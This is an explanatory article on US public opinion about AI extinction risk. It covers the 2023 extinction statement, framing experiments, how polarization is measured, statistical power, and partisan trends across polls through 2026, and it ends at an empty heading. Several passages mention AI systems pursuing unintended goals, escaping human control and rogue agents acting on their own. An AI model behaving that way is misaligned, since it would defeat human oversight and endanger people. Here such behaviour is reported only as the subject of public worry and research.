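# Does warning that AI could end humanity unite or divide the public?

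## The question and how it can be measured

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent, worldwide loss of human control. The worry is that developers will build systems that are more capable than people and act on goals nobody intended, and that nobody will be able to stop or correct them. Specialists disagree about how likely this is. Among AI researchers who answered a question about it in a 2023 survey, the median estimate was 5% and the mean was 16.2% (Kestin and Soares, 2026, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*).

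The warning that AI could end humanity circulated for years among a fairly small group before it reached a mass audience in 2023. By then, O'Brien wrote for the Associated Press, a new generation of chatbots had heightened worries about machines outsmarting people. Scientists, company heads and campaigners have repeated the warning since. Whether it unites or divides supporters of different parties depends a good deal on what counts as division.

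### The statement of May 2023

The best-known version of the warning is a single sentence that the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published on 30 May 2023. It says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people signed it, according to Roose (2023), *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*. The signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who have both won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. No leader of Meta had signed, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

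The organisers meant the public to hear the statement. They wrote in a preamble, reproduced in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), that people find it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks and that a short statement might open up discussion. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, wrote in an email that Vincent quoted in *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI* that the public "deserves to know what the stakes are". Hendrycks hoped for the kind of international cooperation that has limited the risk of nuclear war. The Center also told journalists that the public was already on its side, citing a poll in which 61% of Americans thought AI threatened humanity's future.

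The sentence names no law, agency or party. That probably made it easier to sign, and it also means people can agree with it without committing to a remedy.

### Frames and survey experiments

Political scientists call a speaker's choice of what to stress about an issue a frame. A speaker could present the same bill requiring safety tests for AI models as protection against extinction, layoffs or chatbots that harm children. Extinction framing presents AI mainly as a threat to humanity's survival. Its critics prefer to stress present harms such as biased decisions, deepfake pornography and misinformation. Some of them argue that talk of extinction draws attention away from those harms and suits the technology companies. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) set out to test the claim about attention.

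People who seek out articles about AI catastrophe already differ from everyone else, so comparing people who have heard the warning with people who have not would reveal little about its effect. A survey experiment avoids this problem by randomly choosing who sees the message. The researcher shows the message to one group, asks everyone the same questions and compares the groups' average answers. With enough people, the groups are similar in everything except the message, so the difference between their averages estimates what the message caused, which is called the treatment effect.

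Hoes and Gilardi did this three times in 2024, with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. One group read five headlines, with their opening text, about AI as a threat to human existence. Others read five about immediate harms or five about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the texts would differ in subject but not in tone. The design allows two comparisons that readers of such studies often confuse. Comparing the extinction group with the control group shows the effect of the warning compared with no message. Comparing it with the immediate-harms group shows what a campaigner gains or loses by choosing extinction over another subject. A warning could easily be more effective than no message but less effective than a headline about jobs.

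Kestin and Soares used a weaker design. They surveyed the audience at a Harvard book talk in March 2026, before and after Soares argued that advanced AI threatens human survival. Soares heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Among the 89 people whose two surveys they could match, the median estimate of the risk rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band. But there was no control group, the audience had chosen to come, and Soares was measuring the effect of his own talk. Some of the rise may be politeness, as Kestin and Soares more or less concede when they mention social pressure.

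Even a good experiment measures people's reactions minutes after they read something they might have scrolled past at home. Coppock (2021), in *Persuasion in Parallel*, drew on many such experiments about other political issues and found that the average effect shrank to between a third and a half of its original size after ten days.

### Four meanings of "polarize"

Lelkes (2016), in *Mass Polarization*, observed that people who argue over whether the public is polarized often mean different things by "polarized". Four of those meanings matter for a warning about AI: a wide gap between the parties, a widening gap, backlash in one party, and partisan sorting.

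A wide party gap is a snapshot. At a given moment, supporters of the two parties answer a question very differently:

Party gap = share of Democrats who agree − share of Republicans who agree

A widening gap is a change, and many things besides a message can cause one. An experiment isolates the part that the message causes, the polarizing effect:

Polarizing effect = treatment effect among Democrats − treatment effect among Republicans

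If Democrats start out more supportive, a positive number means the message widens the gap between the parties, and a modest negative number means it narrows the gap. If Republicans start out more supportive, the signs mean the opposite.

Backlash means that a message moves a group away from the view it argues for. In *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, Guess and Coppock (2018) define it formally as a treatment effect with the wrong sign. They point out that researchers can demonstrate backlash but never completely rule it out. A clearly negative average effect among Republicans shows that at least some of them moved away from the message's view. But even if the average is positive, a few may have moved away while most were persuaded, and nobody can observe the same person both with and without the message to check.

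Partisan sorting means that people's views come into line with their party, so that party comes to predict opinion. Baldassarri and Gelman (2008), in *Partisans without Constraint*, measure it as the correlation between people's views on an issue and the party they identify with. Fiorina, in *The Political Parties Have Sorted*, gives the example of a country with 100 Democrats, of whom 70 are liberals and 30 conservatives, 100 Republicans in the opposite proportions, and 100 moderate independents. The gap between the parties in the share of liberals is 40 points. If the conservative Democrats and the liberal Republicans swap parties, the gap grows to 100 points, even though nobody's views have changed and the country has as many liberals, moderates and conservatives as before.

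Fiorina also gives the opposite example, in which every independent joins a party and every moderate becomes a liberal or a conservative. Each party ends up with 105 members on its majority side and 45 on the other, so the party gap is still 40 points. A poll that reports only the gap therefore cannot show whether people's views have moved away from the middle or only their party affiliations have changed.

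People seem to change their views to fit their party more often than they change party to fit their views, and politicians usually shift before the public does. Fiorina finds that Democrats and Republicans in the public began to separate on abortion only after 1992, almost two decades after the Supreme Court's ruling in *Roe v. Wade*. Coppock therefore treats party cues, signals of where a party or its leader stands, separately from arguments. A cue can push the two parties' supporters in opposite directions, which an argument seldom does.

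### An invented example

Suppose 60% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans support a law on AI safety, and each party makes up half the sample. The figures below are made up, and each row shows a different message arguing for the law.

| What the message does | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap | Polarizing effect | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (control group) | 60% | 50% | 10 | – | – |
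| Adds 10 points among Democrats, 4 among Republicans | 70% | 54% | 16 | +6 | +7 |
| Adds 4 points among Democrats, 10 among Republicans | 64% | 60% | 4 | −6 | +7 |
| Adds 10 points among Democrats, takes 4 from Republicans | 70% | 46% | 24 | +14 | +3 |

A message that adds 10 points of support among Democrats and 4 among Republicans persuades both parties but widens the gap between them. If the two numbers were reversed, the gap would shrink from 10 points to 4, although the average effect would still be 7 points. There is backlash only if support falls, for example if Republicans drop from 50% to 46%. If Democrats still gained 10 points, the average would rise by 3, and a campaigner who looked only at the average might well run the advert.

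Something like the first of these cases appears in real data. Coppock and colleagues had people read an article by Rand Paul, a Republican senator, in favour of a flat tax. Among 860 volunteers from an online labour market, Republicans moved 1.13 points towards the flat tax on a seven-point scale and Democrats moved 0.54. Coppock presents this as persuasion in parallel because both parties moved the same way, which is a fair point against theories that predict backlash. But Republicans already liked the flat tax more, so the article also widened the gap between the parties by about 0.6 of a point.

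### Why party differences are hard to detect

Real experiments return estimates with noise in them, and the noise is worse for party differences than for overall effects. Gelman (2023), in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, derives how much worse. Take N people, half of whom see the message, and let σ be the standard deviation of their answers. The overall effect is the difference between two averages, each from N/2 people, so its standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance, is

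√(σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2)) = 2σ/√N

The polarizing effect needs four averages: Democrats with and without the message, and Republicans with and without it. If the parties are equally large, each average rests on N/4 people, and the standard error is

√(4 × σ²/(N/4)) = 4σ/√N

The standard error of the polarizing effect is exactly twice that of the overall effect. For a yes/no question with fairly evenly split opinion, the standard deviation (σ) is about 0.5. With 2,000 people, the standard error is then about 2.2 points for the overall effect and 4.5 points for the polarizing effect. All 2,000 must be Democrats or Republicans, because independents do not help measure the polarizing effect.

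The invented message adds 10 points among Democrats and 4 among Republicans. In an experiment with 2,000 people, its 7-point average effect would be statistically significant nearly nine times in ten, but its 6-point polarizing effect would be significant only about one time in four. An 80% chance of detecting the polarizing effect would require roughly 8,700 people. Backlash is also hard to detect, since a true drop of 4 points among 1,000 Republicans would reach significance only about one time in four.

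These numbers are generous, since Coppock puts the usual effect of an article or advert at around five points in total. A study would need about 78,000 people to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a 3-point effect in one party and a 5-point effect in the other. Coppock thinks differences this small rarely matter politically. That is reasonable for a single message, but perhaps less so for one that people hear for years.

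Gelman gets the factor of 16 in his title by assuming that the difference between groups is half as large as the average effect. An experiment with an 80% chance of detecting the average effect then has a 10% chance of detecting the difference, and the differences that do reach significance are, on average, more than three times the true size. The factor is smaller when the groups differ more, and if a message moves only one party, the difference is as easy to detect as the average effect. Still, finding no significant difference between the parties in an experiment with a couple of thousand people is weak evidence that they moved together, and a large party split in a small experiment deserves suspicion.

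### Who answered, and who paid

Public opinion polls use two kinds of sample. For a probability-based panel, pollsters draw home addresses or telephone numbers at random, so they know each one's chance of selection (Pew Research Center, *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples*). Opt-in samples consist of volunteers who arrive through adverts, email lists or sign-up pages. In 2021 Pew put the same questions to 29,937 adults from three panels of each kind, including its own panel, and reported the result in *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels*. Some volunteers answer at random or lie for the payment. Pew Research Center (2026) considers randomly recruited panels generally immune to these bogus respondents. Pew has also calculated that someone running AI bots through opt-in surveys could in theory make $30,000 a month.

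Random recruitment also has problems. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) reports that a June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults had a margin of error of ±1.8 points and a cumulative response rate of 3%, counting refusals and dropouts at every stage. The margin of error accounts for chance in sampling but not for any differences between the 3% who took part and everyone else. Enns and Marshall (2026), who work for a firm that sells both kinds of sample, argue in *Probability-Based Samples Can No Longer Serve as the Heuristic* that random recruitment alone no longer guarantees accuracy.

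The type of sample matters most for estimating levels, such as the share of Americans who fear extinction. It matters less for estimating a message's effects, because random assignment makes the groups comparable whoever is in them. But an experiment on volunteers, such as Hoes and Gilardi's, which recruited through the paid-survey site Prolific, misestimates the effect on the public if the message affects volunteers differently from other people. To guard against this, Guess and Coppock ran one of their three experiments on a nationally representative sample.

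Polls that campaigners commission raise a separate problem, because the client can choose the wording and decide what to publish. In July 2023 the polling firm YouGov put the Center for AI Safety's sentence to 1,001 American voters for the AI Policy Institute, which presses for regulation of AI, and 70% agreed. Advocates wrote that sentence, and it sets AI beside pandemics and nuclear war, which almost everybody dreads. Agreement also varies with the audience. Kestin and Soares report that about 40% of Harvard undergraduates agreed with the identical words in 2024, against 93% of the people at the book talk before it began. The 70% is best read as the share of voters who will go along with that sentence, and it needs checking against questions from pollsters with no stake in the answer. When a client repeats a question word for word, the change between rounds is more informative than either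 result alone, because any bias in the wording is present both times.

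## How many people think AI could end humanity, and why polls disagree

In July 2023, 76% of American voters polled by the AI Policy Institute said AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. Three months earlier, Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organisation, had asked American adults to name the most likely cause of human extinction, and 4% chose AI. The gap comes from the different questions rather than a change in opinion, and each poll probably gives a fair measure of what it asked.

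Other pollsters' results fall almost everywhere in between. In April 2023 YouGov, which later ran the Institute's poll, asked how concerned people were about AI ending the human race and how likely they thought it was. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), YouGov had people choose from a list of possible causes of extinction, and in *Technology and Its Effects* (2026) it asked about technology in general. The University of Massachusetts Amherst also ran a national survey, reported in *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* (Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues, 2025), and Quinnipiac University Poll published *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) at the end of September.

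| What people said | Pollster | Date and sample | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI "could eventually pose a threat to the existence of the human race" | AI Policy Institute, with YouGov | July 2023, 1,001 voters | 76% |
| Very or somewhat concerned that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival" | Quinnipiac University Poll | Released 30 September 2026, adults | 73% |
| AI "will threaten the future of humanity" | Eichen and colleagues | April 2025, national sample | 56% |
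| Very or somewhat concerned that AI "will cause the end of the human race" | YouGov | April 2023, 1,000 adults | 46% |
| AI at least somewhat likely to end the human race, with no time limit | YouGov | Same survey | 44% |
| Very or somewhat concerned that "a technology" will end the human race | YouGov | February–March 2026, 2,177 adults | 41% |
| Extinction from AI at least moderately likely within 50 years | Rethink Priorities | April 2023, 2,444 adults | 22% |
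| AI among the three causes "most likely to cause human extinction" | YouGov | August 2025, 1,128 adults | 16% |
| Extinction from AI at least moderately likely within 10 years | Rethink Priorities | April 2023, 2,444 adults | 9% |
| AI the single most likely cause of extinction | Rethink Priorities | Same survey | 4% |

The sponsor's views probably don't explain the highest figure. The AI Policy Institute, which sponsored that poll, campaigns for regulation, but Quinnipiac does not, and its figure is only three points lower. The type of sample does not explain much either. YouGov used its opt-in panel for all its surveys, and Rethink Priorities recruited volunteers through Prolific and adjusted their answers to match the population, yet results from these volunteers range from 4% to 76%.

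### Whether it could happen

Someone who puts the chance at one in a thousand can honestly say that AI could eventually threaten humanity, because "could" means only that it is possible and "eventually" sets no time limit. In an April 2023 YouGov poll that offered the option, 10% of people said it was impossible for AI to end the human race. Most of the AI researchers whose median estimate of the risk was 5% would have to say yes to the Institute's question, and no if asked whether extinction was likely.

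News reports often lose this distinction. The Washington Examiner's *Most US voters more ‘concerned’ than ‘excited’ about artificial intelligence development* described the Institute's 76% as voters who worried that machines "will pose a threat to humanity". Eichen and colleagues similarly describe their own result as what Americans worry about in one place and what they believe in another.

"Will" is a stronger word, and 56% of respondents told Eichen and colleagues that AI will threaten the future of humanity, 20 points below the Institute's 76%. Some of that difference may come from the two years between the polls or from the Institute sampling only voters. "Threaten the future of humanity" is also vague. A person who expects AI to ruin schools or elections might well agree with it without expecting anybody to die.

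Quinnipiac's question is about survival, so it is harder to read that way, though people could still have had different dangers in mind. When Quinnipiac asked, 52% said they worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% worried more about autonomous AI agents doing the harm. Many of the 73% are therefore probably thinking of misuse, while many of the best-known warnings are about systems that escape human control. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported in September that most Americans also worry AI models will act on their own to harm people. Both polls followed a run of news about rogue AI agents, which Quinnipiac mentions in its release. A Politico poll from the same month, reported in Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026), also belongs near the top of the range.

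### People who agree with anything

Agreement bias is the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content. It is strongest when people have no settled view of the subject, and in 2023 most of the public had no settled view on whether AI could cause human extinction. The bias probably helped agreement with the Center for AI Safety's statement reach 70% among voters. A pollster can measure it by showing half the sample the opposite statement. If 70% of one half agree that AI threatens humanity and 50% of the other half agree that it does not, at least 20% of people would apparently have agreed with both.

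Some people will also endorse an absurd answer, out of mischief or inattention. Survey researchers jokingly call the share who do this "Lizardman's Constant", after the people who tell pollsters that lizards run the world. AI Impacts, a research group that collected American surveys on AI up to 2023, suspected that this share was relatively high in AI surveys. Three of those surveys asked whether AI was already smarter than humans, and 6%, 10% and 22% of respondents said yes. Rethink Priorities wrote that polls on an unfamiliar topic may also collect "pseudo-opinions", answers that people make up on the spot.

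Small changes in wording seem to have only a small effect. In its second April 2023 survey, YouGov randomly assigned people to three versions of a question about pausing some AI development for six months. Support was 57% with no arguments, 61% when the question cited the technology leaders who wanted a pause, and 60% when it also cited their critics. This is the only one of these comparisons that randomly assigned the wording. In the others, the sample and date also differ, so the size of any wording effect is a matter of judgement.

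### What "concerned" means

YouGov has repeated its question about concern that AI could end humanity more often than any other pollster, and the answers have been fairly stable. In its first poll, of 20,810 adults in April 2023, 46% were very or somewhat concerned. Critics pointed out that two earlier questions might have primed people, one about AI overtaking human intelligence and another that mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity". So YouGov ran a second survey that month that moved or dropped those questions, listed AI among nine possible causes of extinction and let people answer that extinction by AI was impossible. Again, 46% were concerned. The figure was 43% among 1,989 adults that November (YouGov, 2023), then 37% in March 2025 and 43% in June (YouGov, 2025).

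Those changes are small compared with the gap of more than 40 points between the result for this question and Rethink Priorities' 4%. Rethink Priorities pointed out that people who say they are "concerned" might be reporting how probable they think extinction is, how bad it would be, or how anxious they feel about it, and one of these can be very high while another is very low. Extinction is about as bad as an outcome can be, so a person who thinks it very unlikely may still reasonably say they are concerned.

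An April 2023 YouGov survey supports this suspicion. Before any particular cause came up, 43% of people said they were concerned about the end of the human race. Later in the survey, 46% were concerned about AI causing it, and 66% about nuclear weapons. World war, a pandemic and climate change also scored above 43%, while the other four causes scored below it, including an alien invasion at 25%. YouGov calls the higher concern about specific causes the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of rating a specific event as more probable than the general event that includes it. That is a little harsh, because people were reporting concern, not probabilities, and naming a cause may bring the danger to mind.

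The reported level of concern also depends on which answers pollsters add together. Quinnipiac's 73% combines the 38% who were very concerned with the 35% who were somewhat concerned. YouGov reported 46%, but only 18% of respondents were very concerned.

People who express concern about AI in a survey may not worry about it much in daily life. In 2023, Rethink Priorities asked how much people worried day to day about all kinds of negative effects from AI, and 72% said only a little or not at all. The figure may well be different now. The gap between stated concern and daily worry matters to campaigners because people who express concern only when asked are unlikely to vote on it.

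### Likely, and by when

In an April 2023 YouGov poll that set no deadline, 17% of respondents thought AI was very likely to end the human race and 27% thought it somewhat likely. Rethink Priorities asked about extinction within specific periods the same month, and 22% thought it at least moderately likely within 50 years, compared with 9% within 10 years. The most common answer to both of Rethink Priorities' questions was "not at all likely".

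A deadline makes a difference because almost any catastrophe becomes plausible given enough time. YouGov found the same pattern for extinction from any cause, which 18% thought at least somewhat likely within ten years and 51% within a thousand. The deadline probably doesn't explain everything, though. In the survey where 44% called extinction by AI likely, 62% said the same of extinction by an act of God and 25% of extinction by an alien invasion. The answers about aliens suggest that many people say "somewhat likely" when they mean only that they can imagine something happening. More recently, in June 2026, about a quarter of registered voters told The Argument, an American magazine, that AI was likely to cause human extinction.

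People may also hide what they think. Rethink Priorities asked its respondents to guess how many Americans would call extinction by AI within ten years at least moderately likely, on the theory that people are franker about others' views than their own. The average guess was 18% and the median 13%, while 9% of respondents called it that likely themselves. Some may have hidden their view for fear of appearing unhinged, or people may just be bad at guessing what others believe. Rethink Priorities acknowledges that its data cannot separate the two explanations.

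### Picking from a list

The lowest figure, Rethink Priorities' 4%, comes from a question that asked which danger was most likely to end humanity. Such a question measures how people rank AI against other dangers, so the figure can be low even when fear of AI is high. If everyone in a country gave nuclear war a 30% chance of ending humanity and AI a 25% chance, nobody would name AI as the most likely cause, and the result would be 0%.

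Rethink Priorities let respondents pick only one cause, and 4% picked AI, fewer than picked any of the other four named causes, including nuclear war (42%) and pandemics (8%). When YouGov let respondents pick up to three in August 2025, 16% picked AI, behind nuclear war (55%), climate change (34%), a pandemic (26%) and an asteroid (22%). In the same YouGov poll, 3% picked a zombie apocalypse and 2% an alien invasion, which gives a rough idea of how many people will pick even an implausible option. AI's 16% is clearly above that level, but its 4% in the Rethink Priorities poll is close to it.

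The limit of three choices only partly explains why more people didn't choose AI. The percentages for all the causes add up to 208, so people on average used only about two of their three choices. Many who left AI out could have included it without dropping another cause. Yet less than two months earlier, YouGov had found 43% concerned about extinction by AI. Presumably a large share of these people find AI worrying when a pollster brings it up but don't think of it as one of the main ways the world might end.

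### Whether wording changes the party gap

A negative party gap in this table means that Republicans were more worried than Democrats.

| Question | Date | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single most likely cause (Rethink Priorities) | April 2023 | 3% | 6% | −3 |
| "Could eventually" threaten the human race (AI Policy Institute) | July 2023 | 75% | 78% | −3 |
| "Will threaten" humanity's future (Eichen and colleagues) | April 2025 | 60% | 53% | +7 |
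| Among the three likeliest causes (YouGov) | August 2025 | 12% | 18% | −6 |
| Concerned that "a technology" will end the human race (YouGov) | February–March 2026 | 46% | 37% | +9 |

The two questions from 2023 were very different and produced levels of 4% and 76%, but both showed a three-point gap between right and left. The gap that year could look larger when measured by how people voted. HotHardware's *Most Americans Fear AI Is A Threat To Humanity* reported a poll in which 70% of Donald Trump's 2020 voters said AI poses a threat to humanity, against 60% of Joe Biden's. The right was slightly more worried than the left on all three questions.

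Equal gaps in percentage points can still be misleading. If only 4% of people pick an answer, the parties can't differ by 20 points, and 6% against 3% means Republicans were twice as likely as Democrats to pick AI. At 78% against 75%, the parties were nearly identical. The three-point difference in the Institute's poll is also well within the margin of error for a sample of 1,001.

In 2025, question wording seems to have changed both the size and the direction of the partisan gap. In April, Democrats were 7 points more likely than Republicans to say that AI will threaten humanity's future. In August, they were 6 points less likely to put it among the three most likely causes of extinction. Climate change mostly explains the reversal, because 56% of Democrats chose it, compared with 12% of Republicans, and choosing it left fewer of the three choices for AI. Rethink Priorities noticed the same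 shift in 2023. If climate change is left out of the August count, AI received about 7% of Democrats' remaining choices and 10% of Republicans'. The 6-point gap is also within its margin of error, which is about 7 points after allowing for YouGov's weighting.

A list is a poor way to measure the party gap on AI, because the result depends on what else is on the list. Questions that ask people to rate AI by itself are better, and Democrats have been more worried than Republicans on those questions in 2025 and 2026. The early 2026 survey found a 9-point gap, which is larger than its margin of error of about 7 points. But it is weaker evidence than that suggests, because YouGov asked about "a technology", and some respondents may have been thinking of nuclear weapons or engineered viruses. News reports that present its 41% as a figure for AI are mistaken.

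YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* (September 2026) provides the clearest evidence of the gap between liberals and conservatives. The two groups were about equally worried in 2023, when 42% of liberals said they were concerned that AI would end humanity, compared with 45% of conservatives. When YouGov repeated the question in 2026, the figures were 61% and 44%. Differences in wording or pollster cannot easily explain the 19-point rise among liberals.

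These groups are based on ideology rather than party, and the gap between Democrats and Republicans is probably somewhat smaller because both parties contain moderates. Some people may also have started calling themselves liberal since 2023 without changing their view of AI, like the voters who swap parties in Fiorina's example. But the usual claim that Americans worry about extinction regardless of politics rests largely on polls from 2023 and early 2025, and it was more accurate then than it is now.

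Party is not clearly the deepest division, even in 2026. In April 2023, 60% of adults under 30 were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over. So were 63% of people who used AI tools often, compared with 37% of those who never did. The age gap was about ten times the gap between liberals and conservatives at the time. The political gap has since grown to more than half the size of that age gap, and it is larger still on questions about AI's risks in general. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a late September poll in which 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called those risks very serious.

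## How the gap between Republicans and Democrats has moved

Wording alone can change the party gap, so the best way to tell whether the parties have moved is to compare answers to the same question over time. Pollsters have repeated about a dozen questions in the same words and published the answers by party. In 2023 Republicans were more worried. By mid-2025 the parties were equally concerned about AI in general, and in 2026 Democrats have been more worried on almost every repeated question. As before, a negative party gap means that Republicans were more worried.

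### Pew's long series

Since 2021 Pew has asked whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or both equally. Anderson and Bishop (2025), in *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, reported that 51% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans were more concerned than excited in June 2025, compared with 46% and 59% in 2023. The share had been 13 points higher among Republicans and was now one point higher among Democrats. Nine points of that 14-point shift came from a fall among Republicans, and five from a rise among Democrats. The national figure barely moved, from 52% in 2023 to 51% in 2024 and 50% in 2025.

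Republicans were already more concerned about AI than Democrats when the series began in 2021. That year, 31% of Democrats and 37% of all adults were more concerned than excited, so the Republican share must have been in the forties. The 2021 question included an explanation of what AI programs do, and the wording has been identical only since December 2022 (Pew Research Center, 2026). The change probably mattered little, since the national figure was 37% before it and 38% after.

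Republicans and Democrats may have been equally concerned about AI in June 2025 only because the two parties' trends were crossing. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), which covers the June 2026 wave, breaks results down by age, not party. Nationally, 52% were more concerned than excited about AI, the same as in 2023. But the share had risen from 42% to 55% among adults under 30 and fallen from 59% to 47% among people aged 50 to 64. Young adults lean Democratic, so Democrats may well have become more concerned than Republicans, but this is a guess because age and party overlap only loosely.

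Republicans and Democrats did switch places on another Pew question. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that in 2024, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively. In February 2026, the shares were 61% of Republicans and 74% of Democrats, a 29-point swing in the gap between the parties.

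The change of president from Joe Biden in 2024 to Donald Trump in 2026 is the obvious explanation, since people have more confidence in a government run by their own party. A different question, from March 2025, also fits this explanation: Anderson and Bishop found Democrats more likely to trust the European Union to regulate AI than their own country. But the parties also moved apart on a Pew question about US companies, whose leadership the election did not decide. In 2024, 59% of Democrats and 60% of Republicans had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly. By 2026 the figures were 65% and 53%. Either Democrats had come to see the AI companies as allied with Republicans, or the parties had begun to disagree about AI itself.

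### Quinnipiac's two polls

Quinnipiac University Poll telephoned 1,562 adults in April 2025 and another 1,397 in March 2026. Quinnipiac University (2026) lists the questions it asked both times. Trump was president on both dates, so a change of government cannot explain the movement. Each cell shows the 2025 figure, then the 2026 one.

| Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Independents | Party gap |
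|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government is not doing enough to regulate AI | 83% → 88% | 57% → 59% | 67% → 80% | +26 → +29 |
| Businesses are not open enough about using AI | 81% → 84% | 69% → 67% | 75% → 81% | +12 → +17 |
| AI will reduce job opportunities | 65% → 78% | 51% → 61% | 57% → 73% | +14 → +17 |
| The people leading AI development do not represent my interests | 37% → 54% | 29% → 35% | 43% → 54% | +8 → +19 |
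| AI will do more harm than good in my daily life | 50% → 59% | 46% → 52% | 41% → 58% | +4 → +7 |
| I can hardly ever trust information from AI | 20% → 28% | 29% → 29% | 24% → 25% | −9 → −1 |

All six gaps moved in the Democrats' direction, by between 3 and 11 points. None of these changes is convincing by itself. If each poll reached about 400 supporters of each party, a gap would have to change by 10 to 12 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. Six changes in the same direction are stronger evidence than one, but weaker than six independent changes would be, because the same people answered all six questions.

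The gaps grew mostly because worry rose faster among Democrats. Republicans also became more worried, by 10 points on jobs and 6 points on harm in daily life. Independents moved furthest on both questions and on regulation. In 2025 they were less likely than either party to expect AI to do them more harm than good, but by 2026 they were about as likely as Democrats.

### The question about extinction

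Of the repeated questions, only YouGov's question on concern that AI will end the human race is about existential risk. In a survey of 1,099 adult citizens from 31 March to 2 April 2026, YouGov (2026) found that 52% of Democrats, 48% of Republicans and 38% of independents were very or somewhat concerned. The four-point gap between Democrats and Republicans has a margin of error of about 10 points after allowing for weighting, so the two parties could have been equally concerned. The national figure was 45%, almost the same as the 46% in YouGov's first poll three years earlier.

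This seems to conflict with the 17-point gap between liberals and conservatives that YouGov published in September. The results differ partly because party is a less precise measure of political views than ideology. Opinion may also have shifted over the summer, or after the September dispute over slowing AI development. The spring survey alone does not show that Republicans and Democrats disagreed about extinction.

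### The Annenberg panel

The polls described so far questioned new people each time or reached only some of the same ones, so part of any change comes from chance differences in who took part. A panel study reduces this problem by questioning the same people again. The Annenberg Public Policy Center, at the University of Pennsylvania, used a probability-based panel to question 1,330 adults between 17 February and 20 March 2026 and 1,320 between 16 June and 19 July. According to Annenberg's August report, 1,241 people took part in both waves, or 93% of the first group.

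Annenberg also seems to have given each person one party label for both waves. If so, the changes cannot come from people switching party. In Fiorina's example, such switching widens the gap even though nobody's views change.

| Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 77% → 80% | 53% → 58% | +24 → +22 |
| AI's impact on the country over ten years will be negative | 45% → 41% | 38% → 36% | +7 → +5 |
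| Oppose new data centres in my area | 57% → 69% | 39% → 54% | +18 → +15 |
| *of whom* strongly oppose | 37% → 54% | 24% → 36% | +13 → +18 |

Answers to the regulation question changed little. Among all adults, the share who said the government had done too little rose from 65% to 68%, which is within the margin of error. Annenberg also calculated the average change in each person's own answer, which gives a tighter estimate, and found a rise of 3.4 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.3 to +7.1. The rise was slightly larger among Republicans than among Democrats, and the gap between the parties narrowed by 2 points, far too little to distinguish from no change.

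There is clearly a gap between Republicans and Democrats, and it was above 20 points in each of the four polls. The summer wave included 643 Democrats and 515 Republicans, so the margin of error on a 22-point gap is about 7 points. Quinnipiac found a 29-point gap when it asked a different sample by telephone whether the government is doing enough.

Figures for independents are much less reliable. Annenberg's May report on the first wave put the share of independents who wanted more regulation at 72%, but its August report put it at 61% for the same wave. The August report included people who had not named a party among the independents, which raised the group from 115 people to 162. The figures for Democrats and Republicans were the same in both reports.

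### Data centres

AI companies train and run their models in data centres, large buildings full of computers that need a great deal of electricity and often water. Opposition to building new ones nearby rose from 49% to 61% of all adults in the four months between the two waves, which is a very large change for such a short period. Annenberg's confidence interval for the rise runs from about 7 to 17 points, so chance is not a plausible explanation. Opposition rose by similar amounts in both parties, 12 points among Democrats and 15 among Republicans.

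Only strong opposition rose more among Democrats than among Republicans, by 17 points compared with 12, and that difference is small enough to be due to chance. Support fell from 28% to 19% among Republicans and from 16% to 10% among Democrats.

Question wording also affects how much opposition polls find. In March, while Annenberg was conducting its first wave, a Quinnipiac University poll found 65% opposed to an AI data centre in their community, compared with Annenberg's 49%. Annenberg let people answer that they neither supported nor opposed new data centres, and 30% did. People who choose a middle answer may lean one way if a pollster presses them, so some of those who became opponents by summer were probably already close to opposing them in spring.

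A general turn against AI does not seem to explain the rise, because the same people were slightly less likely in the summer to expect AI to affect the country negatively. The objections are local and practical. When Quinnipiac gave opponents three possible reasons, 72% chose electricity costs, 64% water use and 41% noise. The list did not include the danger of AI itself, so the poll doesn't show how many opponents were also worried about that.

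Views of data centres are also unsettled. The correlation between people's answers in the two waves was 0.55, where 1 would mean everyone kept the same position relative to everyone else. Many people must have changed their answer by more than the average change, or in the opposite direction. A party leader may find it easier to sway people with loosely held views later, which is one reason the current agreement may not last.

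### Two majorities and one wide gap

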